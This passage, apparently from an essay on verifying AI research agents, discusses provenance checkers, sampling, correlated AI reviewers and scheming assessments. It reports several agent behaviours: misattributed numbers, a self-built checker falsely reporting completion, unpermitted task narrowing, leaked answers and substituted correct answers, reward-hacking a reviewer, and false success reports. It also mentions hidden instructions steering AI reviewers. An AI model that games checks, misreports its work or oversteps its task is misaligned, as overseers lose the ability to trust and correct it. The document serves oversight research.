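The number of papers that pass the integrity check still depends on the judge. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had a Claude model re-grade 30 of the papers for integrity, and it passed 12, while the first judge had passed 6 of them. Results also varied widely between agents. GPT-6 Astra passed the check on 11 of its 15 papers, while six of the nine agents never passed it. Astra was in effect judging its own work, but the Claude model also rated OpenAI's agents as the most reliable group.

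A reviewer who has only the manuscript will miss many of these defects. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested AI auditors on four common faults in AI-written research. The auditors did about as well as chance when they had only the paper, and much better when they had logs and code. To spot a hand-picked result or a lucky seed, an auditor has to look at the other runs.

Lee and colleagues therefore required a paper and records, including a plan timestamped before the evaluation, a training log for each random seed and a list of what the agent had tried. In 128 of the 135 submissions, the required files or records were inadequate. A director could send many such submissions back within minutes, without reading the paper. This may be unfair when a good finding has poor records, but agents can keep records with almost no effort.

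Before any agent started, an AI model drafted the instructions and criteria, and the scientists made 112 edits. One draft required an improvement on a "vast majority" of five test functions. The final version requires an improvement on at least four of the five, and the new method must match the old ones with half as many measurements.

### Tracing a number to its run

A provenance check traces a reported number to the run that produced it and confirms that the number describes that run. Alfaqeeh and colleagues did this for a sample of numbers from the same 135 submissions. They labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand. Of these, 211 were results and the rest were mostly settings. They could trace 158 results to the right source. Another 47 appeared in the agents' files but described something else, and 6 did not appear in the files at all. So 47 of the 53 unsupported results, or 89%,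 were real values that had been misattributed. Correcting for how they chose the sample lowers this to 81%.

In one paper, an agent reported that a method multiplied the number of quantum operations by 1.57, but the matching 1.57 in its files was the number of seconds a step took. Other agents reported a standard deviation as an error, a single run as an average of three, or the old method's result as the new method's.

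These results suggest that agents misreport numbers more often than they invent them. The results don't show that the agents did all the work they described, because a paper whose numbers are all real can still mention an experiment that never happened.

They also show why it isn't enough to search the files for each number. Such a search accepted 87–95% of the unsupported numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a checker that also compares the words around a number with the label on the stored result:

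1. It takes a number from the paper, along with the words around it or the labels of its table row and column.
2. It finds every entry in the result files that rounds to that number. It ignores the agent's own prose and code.
3. It scores how well each entry's label fits the words in the paper.
4. It repeats the search with ten decoys, which are slightly different numbers. For 0.4583 they run from 0.4573 to 0.4593.
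5. It certifies the number if the best score is at least 0.12 and no decoy scores as high.

The score is:

score = shared words / √(distinct words in both × words around the number)

If there are 10 words around the number and 8 in the label, with 4 in common, there are 14 distinct words. The score is 4 / √(14 × 10), or about 0.34, which is high enough.

For example, one paper reported a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749 bits. The checker certified this number because the agent's files contained 0.87487 under the label `half_chain_entropy_bits`. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000, which matched 24 entries. The checker did not certify that number because the best match was a setting.

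Of the 85 numbers the checker certified, 78 were traceable, a precision of 92%. On papers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues had set aside until the rules were fixed, it was right about 27 of the 29 numbers it certified. It certified only 34% of the numbers that people could trace in those papers (its recall).

With recall this low, the checker's failure to certify a number doesn't show that the number is false. If a paper reported 100 results and the checker did as well as it did on those papers, it would certify about 23. Of the other 77, about 44 would also be traceable, so a director who treated all 77 as false would be wrong about more than half of them. The checker misses a correct number if the sentence contains so many other numbers that the score falls, or if the files contain many similar results with similar labels. Even a number that appears in no file may come from an earlier paper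 or from a calculation that the agent didn't save.

A language model can help with the rest, though it makes different mistakes from the checker. Given the same evidence as the human labellers, Claude Opus 5.5 recognised 95% of the traceable numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted 7. In a test on numbers not used to tune the checker, the model and the checker both accepted 52 numbers, 51 of which were traceable.

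It would be better to prevent the mistakes by having the agents' software copy each number from the result files into the paper, so that the agents can't attach a number to the wrong run when retyping it. The director can then have someone trace the dozen or so numbers that the conclusion depends on, starting with the 2% and the 8%.

### Running the code again

Agents can now do most of the work of a rerun. *CORE-Bench* (2024) tested whether they could reproduce results from 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine using the papers' own code. The best agent at the time completed 60% of the tasks at the easiest level. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that on a corrected version of the hard level, the top agent scored 100% and the next four scored 97.4%.

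Rerunning the code shows that it produces the reported numbers, but a bug will produce the same wrong numbers again. A replication is a stronger test because it repeats the experiment with new data or new code. For the refund paper, the director could give a second group of agents the method description but not the code, and have them collect new ratings. If they also get about 2% and 8%, a coding mistake is unlikely to explain the difference. But if raters who see the records also take more care, the replication will have the same problem.

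### Comparing the code with the paper

In Alfaqeeh and colleagues' analysis, the AI judge's criteria on whether the code matched the paper were not met 52% of the time, a higher failure rate than for any other criteria. One paper reported 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, and another reported ten random seeds when the agent had used nine.

Some AI tools look for such mismatches. *Dude* (2026), for example, uses several agents to compare a paper with its code. But a tool's definition of a mismatch may not cover every difference that matters to the director. The instructions in *SciCoQA* (2026), a project on the same problem, exclude differences in settings such as the learning rate, because people can easily change these in the code. In the refund experiment, using different learning rates for the two groups could produce the whole effect.

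The agents' own checks can also go wrong. In one of Lee and colleagues' cases, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four types of model at two sizes but scheduled them at only one. It then built its completion checker from the schedule, so the checker reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete although four planned runs were missing. Comparing the runs with the original plan would have revealed the omission.

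Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, describe the general problem that, as with a formal proof, a check can pass even when what the tool checked doesn't match the claim in the paper. They suggest changing one thing that should affect the result and running the check again. In the refund experiment, someone could shuffle the labels that record each model's group. This should usually shrink the gap between 2% and 8%. If the gap never changes, the analysis isn't using the labels. Eigner and colleagues have tried their framework only on an example with two claims, so there is little evidence yet of how much it catches.

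### Two papers that the experts rejected

Research can be poor even when the engineering is good. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the main questions from two papers that weren't yet public. The agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and $3,000 of model usage for each question, plus computing for experiments. They did all the engineering the research required, including running hundreds of experiments. People only fixed a bug in the software that ran the agents, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. The original authors then reviewed the results as if for a leading conference and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6.

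The papers would have done well on the first two questions. The agents supplied a single script to reproduce all their results, and Kirgis and colleagues found no misreported results in the final drafts. Asking the third question would have revealed at least one problem, since one paper described its alarm method differently in the main text and the appendix. But the reviewers objected mainly to the design and the conclusions.

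That paper was about models that make predictions from tables of data. The agent had access to such a model's internals and had to design an alarm that goes off when the model's accuracy has dropped on new data. It tried a handful of internal signals, found that none worked well enough, and concluded that no internal signal could help. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "proof by example". The agent also proposed an alarm that didn't use the internals, but Nguyen considered it nearly the same as published methods. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, this alarm scored 0.76 on artificial changes in the data and 0.60 on real ones.

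The other question was whether people can break a language model's personality into traits and control each one by changing the model's weights. The agent picked five traits, including "cheerful" and "verbose", without a good reason, and the results didn't extend to ten traits. It trained models on text typical of a trait, then measured the trait mainly by counting typical words. The reviewer, David Africa, pointed out that this may be circular, since a model can learn to use cheerful words without becoming more cheerful in any other way.

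Both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, so a quick check would have rejected them. But length has nothing to do with the quality of the research, and the agents could have fixed it by cutting a page. For the alarm paper, reading the summary was a more useful shortcut. The milestone was an alarm that uses the model's internals, and the paper's main finding was that this doesn't work, so a director could tell that the agents hadn't met the milestone. But it took an expert to see that the paper gave no good reason to abandon the idea.

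The personality paper offered no such shortcut, because someone had to know how to choose and measure traits. AI reviewers raised many of the same faults in both papers. But there were only two papers, both bad, so we can't tell whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

Both experts had to read a paper closely, but neither review relies on the logs or on reading the hundreds of experiments one by one. This is much less reading than we would expect from the regress objection. The evidence is limited because the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Africa noted, in a comment not meant for the review, that the agent's paper missed the point of the original. However, Kirgis and colleagues saw similar failures when they repeated the alarm task with GPT-5.6 Sol.

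### The experimenters' regress

Sometimes even an expert can't judge an experiment's design without already knowing the answer. The sociologist Harry Collins called this the experimenters' regress in *Changing Order* (1985). Around 1970 the physicist Joseph Weber reported detecting gravitational waves with large aluminium bars. Other physicists built their own detectors and found nothing. Either there were no waves strong enough to detect, or the other detectors weren't good enough. A good detector is one that finds the waves if they are there, but the physicists disagreed about whether they were there, and to settle that they needed to know which detectors were good.

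A research director can have the same problem. Suppose the agents had found that hiding the payment records makes no difference. A director who believes that the records matter may decide that the raters were careless, while one who doubts it may call the experiment excellent. The two might still disagree after reading the logs of all three hundred experiments. The experimenters' regress is therefore as much a problem for output review as for coarse steering. It also affects only the fourth question, since whether the 8% came from the right run doesn't depend on whether the records matter.

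One reply to the regress is to calibrate the method on cases where the answer is known. Weber's critics sent electrical pulses of known strength into their detectors, and their way of analysing the data found these pulses better than Weber's did. Weber could fairly object that real gravitational waves might look different from the pulses, which is why Collins doubted that calibration alone could end the regress.

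But a method can also fail on a case where there is nothing to find. Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher, used such a case in *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (1994). Weber had reported signals that reached two detectors at the same moment, but because of a mix-up over time zones, the two recordings were about four hours apart. This was strong evidence against Weber's analysis, even for someone who didn't know what gravitational waves look like.

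For the refund experiment, the agents could prepare both kinds of case. In 20 trials, they would deliberately reward a different false claim, such as a wrong delivery date. In another 20, they would split the raters into two groups at random and treat both groups the same. Suppose the method finds an effect in 18 of the first 20 trials and 1 of the second 20. A director who was 50% confident that hiding the records matters should then be about 95% confident after a positive result and about 10% confident after a negative one. These figures assume that lies about refunds work like lies about delivery dates, so a director who doubts that should give the result less weight.

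Automated laboratories need such tests too. *Autonomous Research Agents* mentions A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that reportedly made dozens of inorganic compounds. Later scrutiny raised doubts about its method of identifying them. Trying that method on known samples would be one way to find out how far to trust it.

Another reply is to settle what counts as a good experiment before anyone knows the result. The director could give the plan to one expert who thinks the records matter and one who doesn't, and ask both what each possible result would show. If they approve the plan, neither can later call the experiment incompetent just because of how it came out. They can still point to an unforeseen fault, but only one that would have mattered whatever the result.

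Setting the plan in advance doesn't correct a bad design. If neither expert thinks of the raters' extra care, the experiment will go ahead with that flaw. The agents may also depart from the plan. Lee and colleagues inspected the records of 64 submissions and found that the agent had narrowed the task without permission in 21 of them. However, a plan may be only three pages long, so checking the work against it can be quick.

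### How much of the reading software can do

Lee and colleagues provide a rough measure of how much expert reading an AI judge can replace. They gave scientists papers by three of the agents and compared the scientists' criticisms with the judge's verdicts. The verdicts agreed with all 41 criticisms about whether a paper had achieved what the scientist had asked for. They agreed with 104 of the 133 weaknesses that the scientists would raise as journal reviewers (78%), but only 35 of the 73 criticisms about scientific quality and impact (48%). In one case, a scientist objected that a paper summarised earlier work without explaining how it had motivated the new method, while the judge confidently rated the paper's treatment of earlier work as good.

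These figures are for faults that the scientists found, so they don't measure how often the judge would object to something sound. The judge also relied on criteria that the scientists had helped to write, and it might have done worse without them.

For the refund paper, the work might divide as follows. The hours are only illustrative.

| Question | What software can do | What people still do | Hours of skilled time |
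|---|---|---|---|
| Do the numbers come from the runs? | Certify some numbers and find likely sources for others | Trace the dozen numbers that matter most | 1 |
| Does the code run again? | Run it and compare the results | Look into any differences | 1 |
| Does the code do what the paper says? | List possible mismatches | Compare the plan, the settings and the main script | 6 |
| Does the design support the conclusion? | Run the known cases and suggest faults | Two experts judge the plan, then the paper | 16 |

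The total is 24 hours, compared with 75 for reading all three hundred experiments. Two thirds of the 24 hours are spent on the design, where software is least able to replace an expert. As with a test score, more experiments would add little to the total as long as the conclusion rested on the same ten models.

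## Checking by sample and by other AI systems

Some milestones come with neither a certificate nor a score, and the work behind them doesn't fit into one short paper. Suppose the agents have summarised 1,000 published experiments, and the director's team will use the summaries to choose what to try next. The milestone is that the summaries are reliable. Comparing a summary with its source takes half an hour, so checking all of them would take 500 hours. The director can reduce that time by having someone check only some of the summaries, or by having other AI systems check all of them.

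### How large the sample has to be

Suppose someone picks n summaries at random and finds nothing wrong. If a fraction p of the summaries is defective, each pick has a 1 − p chance of being sound, so the chance of finding no defect is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 5% and n = 59, the chance of a clean sample is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. So if 5% or more of the summaries were defective, a sample of 59 would include at least one defective summary more than 95% of the time. This is what statisticians mean when they say that a clean sample of 59 gives 95% confidence that fewer than 5% are defective. For the same confidence that fewer than 1% are defective, the director needs a clean sample of 299. Dividing 3 by the defect rate the director wants to rule out gives about the right sample size, in these cases 60 and 300.

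Reading 59 summaries takes about 30 hours, even if the agents have written 100,000, so the effort of sampling doesn't grow with the amount of work. The director should set the sample size in advance and draw the sample at random after the agents have finished. If one of the 59 is defective, the director can be 95% confident only that the defect rate is below about 8%.

The calculation also assumes that the reader notices every defect. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite controlled trials in which human reviewers found only a quarter to a third of the errors that experimenters had planted in a manuscript, and training helped little. If a reader notices 30% of defective summaries, a clean sample of 59 rules out only defect rates above about 16.5%, and ruling out rates above 5% takes a clean sample of 199. The reader would probably notice more than 30%, because a summary is easier to check than a manuscript,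 but the actual rate is worth measuring.

### One fatal error among a thousand

Random sampling is good for estimating how common errors are but bad for finding a particular one. If one fatal error sits among 1,000 outputs, a random sample of 59 includes it 5.9% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding it, someone would have to read 950 outputs, and the regress objection would be right that checking brings back detailed review.

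Whether a random sample is enough depends on how errors would affect the decision. A few bad summaries would lead the team to pursue a few bad ideas, which is tolerable, so a sample is enough. But one bug in the script that assigns models to groups could reverse the finding about refunds, so someone should read every output that finding depends on.

The agents could list those outputs themselves, but they may leave some out. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) proposes that software keep a record as the agents work. The record would link each claim to its evidence and each output to the earlier ones it came from, and would show which evaluator accepted or rejected it. An engineer can test such a record by copying only the listed outputs into an empty folder and trying to reproduce the conclusion. If something is missing, the attempt should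 fail.

This test won't reveal an experiment that is evidence against the conclusion, since the conclusion doesn't use it. An expert who hasn't seen the agents' list can help by writing down what else would have to be true if the conclusion were right, then looking for experiments that tested it. Reading a random sample of the unlisted experiments also helps. If the agents list 12 of their 300 experiments, a random sample of 59 of the other 288 has about a 20% chance of including a contrary experiment if there is only one, and about a 94% chance of including at least one if there are twelve.

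### AI reviewers that run the code

AI reviewers can read everything, so the director no longer has to choose what to leave unread, but must still decide how far to trust their verdicts. A study led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of the research platform alphaXiv, published in November 2026, provides a lot of evidence on this. Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, describes 936 agents in 35 laboratories that spent twelve weeks writing 936 studies and reviewing each other's work. People chose the topics and budgets but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. Most of the experiments were on small language models, so other agents could check the results by running code.

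The agents were good at checking numbers against files, and reproduced every headline finding they recomputed from saved outputs. They were much worse at reviewing text alone. One laboratory founded a journal whose AI referees produced 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each. Referees that read only the text caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which disclosed the limitation. If half of all drafts had such a flaw, an objection from these referees would raise the chance that a draft was flawed from 50% to only 52%.

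The journal's editor, also an agent, did better by reading code. While the referees were out of credits, it examined three submissions and within 15 minutes found a serious problem in each. In one, the program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key. In another, a script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor's warning, another agent audited its own submission, found leaked answers and withdrew it. Without the leak, the submission's accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

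Running code also helped sort the referees' criticisms. A guest editor turned 276 of them into scripts and ran them on the submitted data. Of the 156 criticisms that referees called major, 77 overturned the paper's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 they called minor. A director who followed up only the major criticisms would have spent half the effort on points that didn't change the conclusion and missed about a quarter of those that did.

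In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) has a reviewer built on a different family of models rerun each study from its records before the agent revises the paper. A director could require the same rerun before anyone looks at a finding.

But running the code doesn't show what the numbers mean. In the 936-agent study, 552 abstracts reported no significant effect, and 68% of them treated this as proof that there was no effect. Agents also plotted thousands of errors caused by a limit on how often they could call a model, and described them as a "collapse" of self-improvement. Every number in that plot could match its file and the description would still be wrong.

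The study also compared 202 of the agents' papers with 202 similar papers by people. Two Gemini models rated the full texts on a ten-point scale without knowing who had written them:

| Quality | Average score of agents' papers, compared with human papers |
|---|---|
| Claims match the evidence | 2.08 higher |
| Experimental rigour | 2.01 higher |
| Detail needed to reproduce the work | 1.27 higher |
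| Significance | 0.30 lower |
| Novelty | 0.39 lower |

These ratings are weak evidence that the agents' papers were correct. The raters were AI models that read only text, and reviewers of that kind did badly elsewhere in the study. The agents' overall advantage also came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones.

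The ratings also seem to understate the gap in novelty. They differ by only 0.39 points, but Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reports that agents introduced far fewer new concepts than people. The gap is much clearer in a separate comparison of work on continual learning (teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones), where 90% of 166 conference papers by people introduced something new, such as a method or a benchmark, compared with 20% of 125 agent studies. This comparison favours people somewhat, because their papers had all passed conference review. Still, a director whose milestone requires a new idea should not rely on an AI reviewer's score for novelty.

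### Eighty-six papers, 33 with human readers

ScientistTwo, a research system from Google, revises its drafts to satisfy an AI reviewer called ScholarPeer. In *ScientistTwo*, Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026) gave the system 107 problems from machine-learning conferences, and it produced papers on 86. ScholarPeer accepted 92% of the 86 papers, while Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI reviewer that had played no part in the system's development, accepted 72%.

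Nam and colleagues also tracked both verdicts on 49 of the papers as the system revised them:

| Stage | Accepted by ScholarPeer | Accepted by Stanford Agentic Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 46.9% | 49.0% |
| After one round of revision | 79.6% | 73.5% |
| After two rounds | 93.9% | 69.4% |

Both reviewers judged that the first round improved the papers. After the second, ScholarPeer accepted seven more papers, while the other reviewer accepted two fewer. A difference of two papers could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the second round did anything except increase the number of papers ScholarPeer accepted. The same problem arises when students practise on the test questions. A director can let agents use one AI reviewer for feedback, but should use a different one to decide whether to accept their work.

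Nine people read 33 of the 86 papers and rated them about equal overall to accepted papers by human authors. This is encouraging, but the 33 were every paper on a problem from one conference, NeurIPS, rather than a random sample, so the ratings are weak evidence about the other 53. The ratings are also average scores for quality, so a director can't use them to work out how many of the papers contain a serious error.

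Gusev and Bernal Neira also relied on AI review in their own runs. Each result had to pass a review by an agent with no memory of the work, and agents often checked work by another company's model. Agents found every error that the two researchers know of, including the major ones, before any person looked at the work. But nobody has independently reviewed the same material, so we can't tell how many errors the agents missed.

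To find out, they propose that experts check a random sample of the claims that agents have accepted, publish the error rate, and repeat this whenever the models change. A field would accept a kind of result on AI review alone only while these audits showed that agents judge it no worse than people do. This seems right to us only for decisions that can tolerate some errors, because a random sample will usually miss a rare fatal error.

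### Reviewers that make the same mistakes

One way to improve AI review is to use more reviewers. If three reviewers each miss 20% of errors, and their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss a given error is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%.

But suppose the reviewers share a blind spot that covers 10% of all errors and accounts for half of each reviewer's misses. All three miss every error in it. Each also misses one in nine of the other errors, so all three miss about one in 729 of those. Together they miss 10.1% of all errors, nearly thirteen times as many as if their misses were independent. A hundred reviewers with the same blind spot would still miss at least 10%.

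Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much AI judges overlap. Nine models from seven companies decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, for 1,000 pairs. The right answer was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli used a standard formula for the number of independent votes that a panel is worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

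Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

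These were older models doing a simple task, and some questions were ambiguous enough that people disagreed too. Current models reviewing research could overlap more or less. But *SynthAVE* (2026), a project on labelling products for online shops, found a similar result, with its 21 AI judges worth about 2.6 independent votes.

The evidence is mixed on how much a director gains by choosing models from different companies. In *SynthAVE* the correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family of models and 0.34 between judges from different families, so mixing families helped. In Kohli's panel mixing made little difference, and the three most similar pairs each combined models from different companies. Giving reviewers different jobs is probably more useful. One could rerun the code, which may fail because of a bug that two text reviewers overlooked. Another could compare the plan with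 what the agents did, and a person could judge the design.

Shared weaknesses also matter if someone tries to fool the reviewers, because a trick that works on one model is likely to work on every copy of it. Torres describes cases where instructions hidden in published figures could steer AI reviewers.

### Who checks the checker?

A director who uses an AI reviewer to check the agents doesn't have to check each of its verdicts. It is enough to calibrate the reviewer on known cases, as Weber's critics did with their detectors. This avoids the strict regress, in which each checker's work must be checked in turn.

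For the summaries, someone could plant one error in each of 40 that were otherwise sound and mix them with 40 that a person has confirmed to be sound. If the reviewer finds 34 of the 40 errors, its estimated detection rate is 85%, with a 95% interval of roughly 71% to 93%. Finding 340 out of 400 would narrow the interval to about 81% to 88%. The sound summaries are just as important, since a reviewer that objects to everything would find all 40 errors. If the reviewer wrongly flags 4 of the 40 sound summaries, its estimated false alarm rate is 10%.

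The director can now estimate how the reviewer will handle the full set. If 100 of the 1,000 summaries are defective, the reviewer should flag about 85 of them, along with 90 sound ones. A person would then read these 175 summaries, which takes about 88 hours. About 15 defective summaries would remain among the 825 that the reviewer passed. If the true detection rate is 71%, it would miss about 29. Preparing the test might take 40 hours, for a total of 128 hours instead of the 500 needed to read every summary.

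The 85% may not hold for new kinds of errors. People plant the errors they can think of, such as a wrong number or a missing control group, but the agents may make mistakes nobody thought of. The agents' mistakes may also be harder to find, because the agents' own checks have already missed them. A reviewer built on a similar model may overlook them for the same reason the agents did.

Suppose the reviewer finds 85% of the familiar kinds of error but only 20% of a new kind, and the new kind makes up 30% of all errors. Its overall detection rate is then 65.5%, which is below the 71–93% interval. The interval accounts for chance variation in the test, but not for kinds of error that the test left out. Planting more errors of the same kinds would narrow the interval without making it more trustworthy.

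It helps if the planted mistakes include real ones from earlier projects and some invented by someone who didn't build the reviewer. The director should also have a person read a random sample of the summaries that the reviewer passed. This can reveal kinds of error that nobody thought to plant, if they are common enough to appear in the sample and the reader recognises them. The chain of checkers then ends with a person reading a fixed number of outputs, and the director has to repeat these checks only when the reviewer or the work changes.

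### Combining tools that work in different ways

Eigner and colleagues try to reduce shared errors by checking each claim with tools that rest on different grounds of trust, meaning different reasons to believe what the tool reports. A proof assistant rests on the rules of logic, for example, while a numerical program rests on calculations that are accurate to within a stated tolerance. Their framework, published in November 2026, has people make decisions at four points:

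1. Before the run, a person states the claims and what would count as success. Software then freezes the list, so that nobody can replace a claim with an easier one.
2. An AI system writes each claim separately for each tool and runs the tools. It then translates what each tool checked back into an ordinary sentence, and a person reviews how it interpreted the claims.
3. An auditor, which may also be an AI system, looks for differences between the claims and what the tools checked. A person decides whether to try again, accept the difference and label it, change the claim or stop.
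4. A person accepts or rejects the final verdicts.

Their example shows why they leave some questions to people. One claim was that the largest value of x·e⁻ˣ, for x of at least 0, is 0.37. The true maximum is 1/e, or 0.36788…, so the claim is true only if 0.37 is a rounded value. The system tested both readings, and two of the three tools refuted the exact reading and proved the rounded one. The third found the value 1/e but couldn't show that it was the maximum. None of the tools could determine which reading the author had meant.

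For the refund paper, the framework's statistical version would run the analysis in two separately written systems, one in Python and one in R. If both produced the same gap between 2% and 8%, a calculation error would be unlikely. But both would use the same data and plan, so comparing their results wouldn't show that the raters who saw the payment records had also taken more care.

The framework can also help people decide which claims to review. Claims that have two readings, or on which the tools disagree, need a person's judgement, while claims that several different tools have proved need less. The tools can still agree and be wrong, because programs written by different people can fail on the same cases. In the current version, one AI system also writes every claim for every tool, so it could misread a claim the same way each time. The tools would then agree, and the claim would appear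 to have no problems.

Eigner and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on a sample of claims with a different model or a human reviewer. If a person who understands the claims rereads 59 of those in which the audit found no problem, and finds that none were misread, the director can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of such claims were misread. The claim the decision depends on could still be one of the misread ones, so the person should read it even if it isn't in the sample.

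## Accepting a conclusion about whether an AI system is safe

Suppose the milestone is "the evidence shows that the next model is safe to deploy". The agents have delivered hundreds of results, and each has passed a suitable check: several kernels accepted the proofs, the scores held up on new questions, and experts read the main papers. The director still has to decide whether the results together support the conclusion. The regress objection is strongest here, and it may even understate the difficulty, because a director who read every result carefully could still get the answer wrong.

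An overall safety assessment combines many pieces of evidence into a judgement of how likely an AI system is to be unsafe. Bowkis and colleagues are mainly concerned with scheming, in which a model strategically pursues a hidden goal. They imagine a company that has each generation of agents research whether the next generation is scheming. If the assessment looks good, the company deploys the new agents, which then help assess their successors. The assessment has to show a low risk and be calibrated, meaning that about 1 in 100 of the models it rates as a 1% risk would be scheming.

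Errors can build up along this chain. If each assessment had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one wrong assessment in ten generations would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Each assessment also has to cover whether people will be able to judge the new agents' research.

### From proxies to a verdict

Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents doing the research aren't trying to sabotage it. Their argument then goes as follows:

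1. Nobody can directly measure whether a very capable model is safe, because that would mean letting it act where it could do serious harm. Researchers use proxies instead, such as honesty tests, experiments on models that they have deliberately trained to misbehave, and probes that read a model's internal activity.
2. Someone has to judge how relevant each proxy is to the model that the company wants to deploy. This is a fuzzy task, and people make systematic mistakes at it.
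3. Some of the research will therefore contain errors that reviewers miss, and agents that learn from the reviewers' approval will repeat them.
4. Someone then has to combine results that share assumptions and methods. Misjudging how much they overlap can make the conclusion badly wrong, even if every result is right.
5. In most fields, later work would expose the mistake. Here the company might discover it only after deploying a dangerous model.

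Suppose a model answers honestly on 99% of 10,000 test questions. The director can confirm that score easily and precisely. But the score doesn't settle whether the model would be honest about a security hole in the system that monitors it, and another 10,000 questions of the same kind wouldn't help much. The same limit applies to the benchmarks on which Anthropic's agents reduced ten kinds of bad behaviour.

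Bowkis and colleagues cite the aether, a medium that physicists once thought carried light, as evidence that a whole field can accept a conclusion without good evidence. Belief in the aether was widespread among nineteenth-century physicists until Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 forced them to give it up. Physics recovered because people could run the experiment and survive being wrong. Fields in which hypotheses are harder to test, such as psychology, have corrected their mistakes less reliably.

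### Why reviewers may miss more of the agents' errors

Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' mistakes in safety research to be harder to find than people's, partly because training on human approval removes the errors that people notice. Suppose the agents' early work contains 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. They catch 50 and miss 50. If training then removes all the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones, the reviewers will catch 5 and miss 45. Reviewers who judge the work by the number of errors they catch will think it has become ten times better, although the number they miss has fallen by only 10%.

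Agents may also make mistakes that a person wouldn't. For example, an agent might name a file `scheming_test.py`, which reveals the purpose of the test to the model taking it. This is easy to fix, but a reviewer may not think to look for it. Models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so the wording of a test could also reveal its purpose.

Other errors may be impossible for anyone to check, because the agents' arguments rely on concepts that people don't have. Reviewers also come under more pressure to read quickly as the agents write more.

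So far, many of the agents' errors are fairly easy to catch. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. They argue that errors will become harder to find, but this is mostly a prediction. Agents are also easier to review than human colleagues in some ways, because a director can run the same agent on the same question a thousand times and keep all its logs.

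### Ten papers that share an assumption

Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each giving evidence that the next model isn't scheming. All ten might assume the same theory of how AI agents behave. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much a shared assumption matters.

Suppose each of ten papers has a 30% chance of being misleading, meaning it would report no scheming even if the model were scheming. If the papers are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million.

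Now suppose that all ten papers rely on one assumption, which has a 10% chance of being false, and that all ten are misleading if the assumption is false. The chance that all ten are misleading is now at least 10%, about 17,000 times higher than if they were independent. Each paper can still have a 30% chance of being misleading if that chance is 22.2% when the assumption is true, since 10% + 90% × 22.2% is 30%. Rating the reliability of each paper separately would therefore not reveal the difference.

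Suppose the director initially gives the model a 50% chance of scheming, and all ten papers would correctly report no scheming if the model were safe. If the director treats the papers as independent, ten reassuring results will lower that estimate to about 6 in a million. Accounting for the assumption the papers share, the director should put it at about 9%. At that level, the model would be far too risky to deploy, even if every component milestone of the form "paper 4 is sound, given its assumptions" had been met.

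Another ninety papers that rely on the same assumption would leave the risk at about 9%. One paper that didn't rely on it, and had an independent 30% chance of being misleading, would lower the risk to about 3%. So asking for evidence that rests on different assumptions is usually more useful than asking for more evidence that rests on the same one.

Some overlaps are hard to find even when a reviewer looks for them. Bowkis and colleagues note that a group of papers can be dependent even if every pair in it is independent. Suppose two coins are tossed, and paper A is misleading if the first lands heads, paper B if the second does, and paper C if the two match. Any two of the papers are independent, so a reviewer who compared them in pairs would find no overlap. But all three are misleading a quarter of the time, twice as often as if they were fully independent.

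The overlap can also change suddenly. If the next model learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had set this possibility aside could fail at the same time. The agents also add to the overlap because they share weights and training data, much as AI reviewers share blind spots.

### Tests that are too dangerous to run

The most direct way to find out whether a model is safe is to deploy it. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a member of the Institute's alignment team, calls this kind of task "unsafe to verify" and describes a trade-off between direct and safe feedback. For example, giving a new drug to patients directly tests whether it works, but they may die, while testing it in a petri dish is safe but the result may not carry over to people.

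Research that makes AI more capable can often proceed in intermediate steps. The note's example is training an AI system to make money. A company could reward the system for the value of a pretend investment account, then a real one, and finally a whole business. Each step gives more direct feedback and risks more money, but a company can lose some money and try again. The system might still turn out to be dangerous, but not because the company measured its profits.

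Safety research may have no such middle ground. Nobody can deploy a dangerous superintelligence, observe the catastrophe and then adjust the training. Rewarding agents for research that looks good to human evaluators is safe, but the research may not actually be good.

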